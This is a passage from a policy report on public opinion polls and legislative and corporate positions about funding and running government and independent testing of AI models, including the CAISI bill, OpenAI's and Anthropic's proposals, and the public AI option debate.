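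Both figures understate how strongly people favoured one option when they had a direct choice. In about 43 per cent of pairs, the two proposals had the same objective, so it couldn't affect the decision. When the objectives differed, about 61 per cent of people must have chosen safety. By the same calculation, about 52.5 per cent chose government over companies, which is close to an even split.

The table shows both gaps by country, in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred companies, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

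| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people favoured government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily where the state seems poorly equipped to govern complex technology, or where companies are the main users of AI. If so, the public might want the state to test whether models can help people with weapons but see less need for it to run an office chatbot, though the experiment covered neither service.

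The modest overall preference for government may partly reflect the survey itself. The preference was about 4 points stronger in the second set of proposals people saw than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. These differences and the overall figure imply a preference of only about half a point in the first set. The preference for safety did not clearly change with the order of the sets.

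The experiment also compared government authority only with self-regulation by companies. Participants could not choose an independent evaluator, and no proposal specified who would test AI systems or what the tests would cost.

### Who wanted regulation most

Before the experiment, participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at an average of 5.3 out of 7. Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology did not predict these ratings. People on the left and right also differed only modestly in their preference for government authority, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected the left to prefer it more strongly. The modest differences are a little surprising, because the measure of ideology included views on public ownership of industry.

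People who trusted their government supported regulation no more than others did, but they more strongly preferred that the government be in charge of it. Even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred the government.

Support for regulation rose with income. Compared with otherwise similar low earners, middle earners scored 0.39 points higher on the seven-point scale and high earners scored 0.62 points higher. Older people, better-educated people and those who knew more about AI were also more supportive.

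Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high incomes, a high level of education and professional or managerial jobs (the elite) with people who had none of these advantages. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government authority was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and where the elite respondents lived may explain part of these differences. High earners made up 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese one, but only about 13 per cent of the British and American samples. Respondents in India and China had the weakest preferences for safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government authority.

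### Outside tests and government tests

American polls have repeatedly found broad support for AI rules. In October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February and March, 65 per cent of 1,330 citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In a follow-up in June and July, the figure was 68 per cent (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

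Support for outside tests is just as broad. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether independent third parties should have to review the most powerful models. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) puts support at 89 per cent, with Democrats and Republicans only 4 points apart.

Gallup came closest to separating support for independent testing from support for government testing. With the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is concerned with American competitiveness in technology, it asked who should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run the tests and 48 per cent wanted the government to. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

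The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 71 per cent supported a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems, while 59 per cent supported tests by government experts. Both questions included arguments for and against.

In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against regulating AI. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, while between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 per cent wanted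 to require AI programs to pass a government test.

This is good evidence that support for government tests can survive a debate. But the Maryland questions were about AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. People may trust the government to check a hiring program for discrimination, which is already illegal, without trusting it to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

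Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a survey of Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 per cent wanted AI testing to be mandatory, 17 per cent wanted it to be voluntary and 12 per cent wanted companies to release models without testing. ARI had a stake in the result, as its own announcement of the poll, Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, mentions that the group had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing.

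| Pollster | Who would do the testing | How people could answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent third parties | Support or oppose | 89% |
| Gallup | Independent experts | Choose any of several testers | 72% |
| Gallup | The government | Choose any of several testers | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies, as a legal duty | Support, oppose or not sure, after arguments | 71% |
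| AI Policy Institute | Government experts | Support, oppose or not sure, after arguments | 59% |
| Program for Public Consultation | The government, for AI that makes decisions about people | Give a view after a briefing and arguments | 79% |
| ARI, Republican voters only | Independent testers | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | 71% |

Support for government testing ranges from 48 to 79 per cent. The lowest figure comes from the only question that listed independent experts as an alternative. When people can only accept or reject government testing, many probably accept it because they want someone other than the company to do the testing.

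### How wording changes the answers

Even within one poll, support for a policy can depend so much on the alternatives offered that its advocates and opponents can both quote accurate figures in their favour. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative to the ban was a set of compulsory safety measures, only 21 per cent did.

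Leaving out a "not sure" option also inflates support. Verasight's 89 per cent includes everyone who would have chosen that option but leaned towards yes without it. Verasight's headline for another question was that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. On that question, respondents could say they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion, and 56 per cent did. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

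Naming a politician also affects support. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of its sample that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Republican support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. ARI named a politician from Republicans' own party when it asked them whether they agreed with President Trump's statements that advanced AI needed some safeguards. Eighty-nine per cent agreed, but some of them were probably agreeing with the president more than with the policy.

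### Why Democrats now doubt the government more

In 2024, 54 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 74 per cent for Democrats and 61 per cent for Republicans, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each group includes people who lean towards that party.

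The most likely explanation is that Joe Biden was president at the time of the first survey and Donald Trump at the time of the second. Republicans did not become more doubtful, as they would have if Americans in general had lost faith in regulation. But two surveys can't rule out other causes. Democrats also lost some confidence in AI companies, so growing unease about the whole industry may explain part of the change.

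Voters can expect an administration to regulate AI badly and still prefer it to the companies. Democrats who doubt the government still want it to act. In the Annenberg survey, which overlapped with Pew's, 77 per cent of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans. In a June Verasight survey, about half of each party said the government should have the final say in a safety dispute with an AI company.

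This may be a problem for a government evaluator closely tied to the president. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65 per cent of Republicans but only 56 per cent of Democrats supported tests by government experts. With about 350 voters in each party, the gap could be due to chance, but its direction fits Pew's results. Support for writing CAISI, the American government evaluator, into law was almost identical, at 67 per cent among Democrats and 66 per cent among Republicans. Respondents to that question were told that a future administration could otherwise abolish the body, and some Democrats may like a permanent evaluator more than one that answers to Trump.

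### Public models and public ownership

No poll seems to have asked Americans whether they want a free chatbot with safety terms set by a public body. The closest question comes from the research organisation RAND, which asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

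The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion. Among people who chose a type of organisation, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports a similar preference among 2,051 adults in September 2026, who mostly thought that companies and the government should manage AI together.

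South Korea's AI for All, which companies run with help from taxpayers, could be called a public-private partnership. But people who chose that answer may have imagined anything from a joint laboratory to a government inspector in a company's office. Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as preferences about oversight, although the word "operate" suggests running the system. The question therefore can't show whether people want the state to provide AI or only to supervise it.

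Public ownership is also a separate issue. When Verasight's question did not mention Sanders, 69 per cent of adults supported transferring stock in AI companies to a public fund. The fund would give the public a share of the companies' profits, and perhaps some influence over them, but the companies would still build and sell the models. A taxpayer-funded chatbot, by contrast, would cost the state money and leave private shareholders with their stock.

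The People's Policy Project, a think tank that campaigns for public ownership, commissioned a poll of only Democratic voters. Its report, *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), reports that far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Respondents could have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean one state-run chatbot or the nationalisation of the whole industry.

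### Who should pay

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked 6,594 people how the government should fund a programme to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), found that 49 per cent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, 27 per cent chose a tax on people with more than $50 million, and the remaining quarter were not sure. The survey did not offer a tax that respondents would be likely to pay themselves.

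Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate June poll in which 1,000 adults chose from a list of policies. The most popular, chosen by about 40 per cent, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, which would make most voters better off at the expense of those taxed.

These answers suggest that a levy on developers would be more popular than a general tax, and they fit the proposal for a pooled fund that companies pay into. But they don't show that people would support either a levy or a tax for safety testing. No American poll seems to have asked about a tax for AI safety or put a price on a public chatbot, so there is little data on the central question of who would support public funding.

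The missing price may not matter much for testing at current budgets. CAISI's $10 million in fiscal 2026 came to about 3 cents per American, and few people who want government tests would change their minds over that amount. The price matters more for a large evaluator or a national chatbot. Giving everyone a chatbot as good as the best commercial models would cost far more than the few dollars per citizen South Korea plans to spend on AI for All in 2027.

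People give up nothing by expressing support in a survey, so their support may also be shallow. Early in 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose's research, although it had risen faster than any other. It has become more prominent since then, but a voter can sincerely support testing and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

### What the income breakdowns suggest

The voting models predict that high earners will want the most spending on evaluation, and middle earners the most on a public chatbot.

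In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation rises steadily with income, which matches the predicted order for evaluation. This is weak evidence for the theory, though, because people were only agreeing that AI requires regulation. The models are about how much tax someone would pay for a better service, and a low earner who is content with less spending might still agree strongly that rules are necessary. The elite's weaker preference for safety counts against the theory, unless differences between countries explain it.

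The RAND survey shows no sign of the predicted middle-income peak in support for public models. No income group differed clearly from the poorest households, those on less than $25,000, in its trust in the US government to operate advanced AI. But compared with the poorest households, the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were about two and a half times as high for households on $50,000 to $100,000 and nearly three times as high for those on $100,000 or more. Richer people may like partnerships more, or they may be more likely to have an opinion.

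Verasight found roughly even support for the transfer of company stock across income levels. Self-interest alone would probably make richer people less supportive, since they own more shares. Worries about AI also vary little with income. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, similar majorities at all income levels saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

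There is hardly any evidence for or against the prediction that high earners who pay for a commercial chatbot will oppose a tax to fund a public one. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 per cent of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of non-users. But many heavy users pay nothing, and someone who dislikes regulation might still welcome a free public service.

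Most of these polls are also too small to compare groups reliably. If a pollster divides 1,500 people equally into three income groups, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 6 points. A real gap of 4 points would usually go undetected.

### A survey that would test the predictions

A good survey would let people choose between budgets and show them what each would cost them. For example, spending $1 billion a year on testing, a hundred times CAISI's budget, would cost about $3 per American. Under a flat-rate tax, someone with half the average income would pay $1.50 and someone with five times the average would pay $15. Participants could choose no programme, this one or one of several larger ones, or say they are not sure.

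Other participants would make the same choice about a public chatbot. Half would be told that commercial chatbots would stay available, and the rest would be asked to imagine that everyone had to use the public one. The comparison would isolate the effect of being able to opt out, though no government is likely to ban commercial chatbots. If the models are right, high earners will want little or no spending in the first case and the most in the second. If their answers barely differ between the two cases, something other than self-interest is probably behind them.

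The researcher could also randomly vary who runs the service and who pays for it. Each participant would consider a service run by a government agency, a private firm or a non-profit, and funded by either income tax or a levy on developers. This would separate support for state testing from support for outside testing, and show how much support depends on someone else paying. Another question would identify participants who already pay for a commercial chatbot.

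With 2,000 people in each income group, the margin of error for a difference between groups would be about 3 percentage points. Comparing the versions within each group would take more people, perhaps as many as Lundgren and Tallberg recruited across seven countries.

Survey respondents can promise money that nobody will collect, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. To check their answers, a researcher could give small groups of participants real money in proportion to their incomes and let each group vote on a flat-rate contribution to an AI evaluator. Everyone in the group would then pay the winning rate, including those who voted against it.

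## What companies, legislators and campaigners have backed

Politicians and companies can promise money as easily as survey respondents can, but they leave more evidence. A bill contains a figure, committee records list the amendments that members withdrew before a vote, and a company's draft law can be compared with what the company proposed a few months earlier.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

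On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI received in 2026.

Three weeks earlier, the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have authorised $300 million for CAISI over three years ($100 million a year), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. H.R. 9363 offers CAISI less, at $120 million over six years.

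Senior members of both parties wanted CAISI to get more than $20 million a year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop. But Obernolte withdrew his amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure.

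Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He described testing and evaluating models as important work that needed money, but did not name a sum. He had been less enthusiastic about CAISI's testing work in January, when he supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk.

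The House Science Committee's official record shows that members expanded CAISI's duties without giving it more money. By voice vote, they added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and monitoring of AI systems that carry out AI research. Members withdrew the $100 million amendment, another that would have let CAISI hire as many technical experts as it needed, and a third, from Lofgren, on appropriations and the repayment of loans.

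Babin said he did not want the funding level to undermine the bill's progress. This is plausible, because a larger sum might have lost the bill votes on the House floor, and the sponsors could still raise the figure later. But withdrawing the amendments also let members praise CAISI without voting to spend anything. A recorded vote for $100 million would have been better evidence of support, since an opponent could have used it against the members who cast it. The cost hardly explains the caution, because $100 million a year is about 30 cents per American.

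By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January, when the new Congress takes over, will have to start again.

### Who asked for a government evaluator

AI companies were calling for public funding of this work before CAISI existed. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic urged Congress to raise funding for NIST's AI programmes by $15 million. It argued that regulators would need reliable ways to measure AI systems whatever rules they chose.

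In October 2024, more than 60 organisations asked congressional leaders to put the American AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law and give it the resources it needed, though they didn't specify an amount. The letter came from ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and a safety advocacy group. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, as did safety campaigners such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

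Self-interest and public spirit would each have led a company to sign the letter. The institute's testing was voluntary, and it charged developers no fees. It gave them access to government expertise and perhaps gave states a reason not to write their own rules. Campaigners wanted a permanent public evaluator that might later gain stronger powers. The letter asked for nothing that helped the companies at the expense of safety, although the alliance resembles one of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some groups support a policy for profit and others on principle.

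Fewer organisations endorsed the 2026 bill than an earlier bill to establish the institute. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers of the earlier bill, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists only two for the 2026 bill, ITI and SeedAI. The companies may still have supported the institute, since large firms often let a trade association speak for them, and OpenAI called for a permanent CAISI in the same month the committee voted.

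Requests for actual spending are more informative than endorsements of a bill that only authorises it. In April 2026, 26 organisations asked House appropriators to increase NIST's funding, including CAISI's. They included safety groups, universities, trade associations and a few companies, such as the business software firm Workday, but no frontier lab. The labs supported the institute's existence more visibly than this request for its budget, though they may have made the same request privately.

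FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the Software & Information Industry Association and two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, supported a bill under which CAISI would write voluntary standards and develop tests. The bill did not make testing compulsory, so its supporters did not have to agree on who should pay for compulsory tests.

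### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposed building up CAISI in stages. Congress would first make it permanent and give it "sufficient funding", which OpenAI did not define. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

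Private evaluators would also have work. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine areas such as security and the use of AI to speed up AI research. CAISI could give grants to new evaluators. Taxes would therefore pay for the government's tests and help create a private evaluation industry, while developers would pay for their own audits.

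OpenAI's public-interest argument is that only the government has access to classified intelligence and expertise in weapons. Some of its proposals would also burden OpenAI itself, which would have to publish CAISI's findings, explain how it had responded to them, report serious incidents and remain liable for severe harm.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares the blueprint's title, examines what carrying out the proposals would require. Khan points out that the plan would leave the issuer-pays problem in place. The tests and audits could also be a costly barrier for a start-up about to reach the frontier. OpenAI says it wants to avoid locking in today's industry structure, but whether its plan would avoid this depends on who pays and where the law draws the line between large and small developers, neither of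 which the blueprint specifies.

The rule on missed deadlines, which would automatically permit a release if CAISI had not finished its tests in time, gives the clearest reason for suspicion because it helps developers and does nothing for safety. The busier CAISI was, the more likely a model would be released before its tests were finished. OpenAI may have feared that an understaffed agency or a hostile president could block a release by never finishing the tests. That fear is plausible, since the administration delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would also prevent indefinite delays, while giving CAISI more time.

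OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Its head of global affairs argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The federal government has more relevant expertise, but Khan warns that Congress could override the states years before CAISI is ready. The risk is greater if Congress keeps CAISI's authorised budget at $20 million, because hiring scarce experts and building secure computing systems will be expensive.

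OpenAI and the White House also disagree about which part of the government should do the testing. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI preferred CAISI, a civilian body, while the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. OpenAI's preference may be sincere, but it would also suit a company that wanted to help shape the tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' knowledge, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders check them.

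### What Anthropic proposed in June and in October

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, focused more on evaluators' independence. It recommended funding evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that none would depend on a particular developer. A government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes were high. Anthropic also thought a government evaluator might eventually replace private ones.

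These obligations would apply only to companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An industry fund that charged only those companies and assigned their evaluators would almost exactly match the arrangement that the theories of lobbying predict frontier labs will not campaign for.

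Anthropic later gave some congressional offices a draft bill, which became public in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and labs could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model.

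| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluator | Government funding or a pooled fund, among other ideas | The developer may pay |
| Qualifications | Explore a licensing system | Registration, with no licence |
| Choice of evaluator | Possible random assignment of highly rated evaluators | The developer chooses |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including fines, bans and court orders | A court order, if the risk is imminent |

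Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but criticised its lack of licensing. He argued that auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Bullock's comments and those of harsher critics in his newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Several of these critics objected most that the bill would override state laws while setting a very high bar for federal action.

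Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic was still considering how to stop "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for independent evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company need not circulate its ideal bill. But he thought that offering this one as a template showed Anthropic would settle for a compromise he found unacceptable.

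Anthropic also had reason to distrust the executive branch, which had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that fear of abuse could justify weaker emergency powers. The same fear might explain the lack of licensing, because an administration could refuse to license evaluators it disliked. But it does not explain why the draft let developers choose and pay their evaluators, since an administrator independent of the president could run a pooled fund. Self-interest could easily explain the omission, but so could haste or the difficulty of turning a new idea into law.

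### Private verifiers or government staff

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to be reviewed by independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, welcomed the bill because it would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

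Fathom has a stake in the success of an idea it has championed. But it also asked for the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent, which would do little for Fathom's own standing. This suggests that it cares about the results as well as the market for verifiers.

Khan questions whether America needs this market for private assessors. Licensing them makes sense when the government has too many assessments to do itself, as with the security of cloud computing services. But there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner. They would not depend on the labs for payment and could more easily use classified information. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may be better if the number of models grows.

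OpenAI argues against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper", and what happened to CAISI in 2026 supports that argument. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, private evaluators could still publish theirs. But having several evaluators helps only if developers can't choose the most lenient one. OpenAI's argument is better than Khan's on protection from political interference, but worse on cost and speed.

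Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. The two groups may agree only on the general principle, since a lab that wants to choose its own auditor and a campaigner who wants a regulator to assign one can both say they support outside audits.

### The argument over a public option for models

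The bills on CAISI are about testing. A separate debate, mostly among academics and think tanks, is about whether the state should also offer AI models to the public.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make two main arguments for a public AI model. First, voters could remove the politicians responsible for it, whereas companies answer to their owners. Second, a company that charged too much or treated its users badly would risk losing them to the public service, so it would have to offer something at least as good.

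The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the state is competent to provide AI and warns of the danger of state control. Its doubt about competence challenges the argument that a public service would set a baseline for companies, since they have little reason to match a service that nobody wants to use. South Korea's trouble hiring specialists shows how hard it can be for a government to build AI itself.

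Supporters can reply that the government doesn't have to build the model itself. It could hire companies to do so or adapt an open model. The public model doesn't have to be the best either, because even a mediocre free alternative limits what a company can charge. But competition only improves things that users care about. People might leave a company that sold their private conversations, and parents might leave one that was careless with children. A public option could therefore raise standards of privacy and child protection, but it would do little about misuse, which mostly harms people other than the user.

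Critics of state control worry that a government could read citizens' conversations or make its model flatter the people in power. Supporters can answer that citizens could still use commercial services, and that publishing the model and its training data would make political bias easier to detect. A sceptic could point to how easily the White House removed CAISI's director. But private ownership does not fully protect against government interference either, since the same administration forced a private company to suspend its models.

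The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal argue for public AI on national security grounds. If a government relies on a few companies for technology it needs for defence, those companies can raise their prices or put their commercial interests ahead of the country's. With its own models and engineers, the government would have a fallback and could better judge what contractors were selling.

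A critic could reply that governments already buy most of their weapons from private firms, and could protect themselves by using several competing suppliers. This reply is weaker if only two or three companies can supply what the government needs. Even if Sitaraman and Pascal are right, their argument is a much stronger reason to fund a secure model for officials and soldiers than a free chatbot for everyone else.

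Congress has shown more interest in public computing power than in public chatbots. On the day it approved the CAISI bill, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers and data. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The argument for a public option is similar, since the state would supply something people could otherwise get only from a few firms. But researchers are a small group, and the programme would not take customers from commercial chatbots, so the vote is poor evidence of support for a public service that competed with them.

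AI companies can also profit from public services. Anthropic says it has built a pilot assistant for the British government's website. A lab may be willing to sell a government the model for a public chatbot but oppose governments training their own models.

### Campaign money

Campaign spending is better evidence of what a company cares about than signing a letter, because it costs more. Meta put $65 million into AI-related political spending for the 2026 midterm elections but later withdrew $25 million. Mowshowitz described the money as opposing regulation and took the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. Meta may have had other reasons, and neither decision shows what it thought about a tax-funded evaluator.

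Anthropic donated to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. In explaining the donation, Anthropic said that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and that developers of dangerous models should have to undergo independent evaluation. This made testing a campaign issue, but not necessarily public funding, since a candidate could support both demands and still expect developers to pay the whole cost.

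### How the predictions fared

The theories of lobbying predicted that frontier labs would want taxpayers to pay for evaluation and to keep their own choice of evaluator. The evidence mostly fits this prediction, but it is much stronger for some groups than for others.

| Group | What it has done | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Asked for a tax-funded evaluator; OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft let developers hire their own auditors or evaluators | Good, except that both companies would spare smaller rivals |
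| Smaller developers | Cohere endorsed the 2024 bill; a few small AI companies asked for more NIST funding in 2026 | Good, but from few cases |
| Evaluators and their advocates | Fathom supported compulsory private review and licensing; the non-profit evaluator Humane Intelligence endorsed the 2024 bill | Mixed |
| Agencies | Kratsios said CAISI needed more resources, after the White House had proposed cuts to NIST | Unclear |
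| Safety campaigners | Joined companies in supporting a government evaluator; criticised Anthropic's draft as too weak | Good |

Stigler's theory fails most clearly on the exemption for smaller rivals. It implies that established companies will favour rules that burden their competitors, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both aimed their proposals at the largest developers. They may believe small companies pose little danger, and they may also have realised that a law covering start-ups would be harder to pass. The rules could still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, as Khan fears.

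Humane Intelligence's endorsement is consistent with the prediction about evaluators, because the 2024 bill would not have replaced evaluators' paid work. The prediction about agencies is hard to test from public statements, since Kratsios speaks for the White House and CAISI's staff can't openly lobby for a larger budget. The record contains almost no evidence on whether American labs would oppose a public chatbot, because nobody has come close to creating one.

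Much of the record consists of statements that the speaker could have made just as easily without meaning them. Examples include the 2024 letter and supportive remarks about CAISI's budget from legislators who then withdrew their amendments. OpenAI's call for "sufficient funding" is hardly stronger evidence of commitment, because it includes no figure. Its support for mandatory tests and continued liability is stronger evidence, because a law based on those proposals would cost the company money.

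Anthropic's June framework came closest to refuting the prediction about labs, since it suggested a common industry fund and the random assignment of evaluators. But the framework was a policy paper, and the company left both ideas out when it wrote a bill. If the proposals it has promised on evaluators put both ideas back as legislative language, and it lobbies for them, the prediction will be wrong about at least one of the largest labs.
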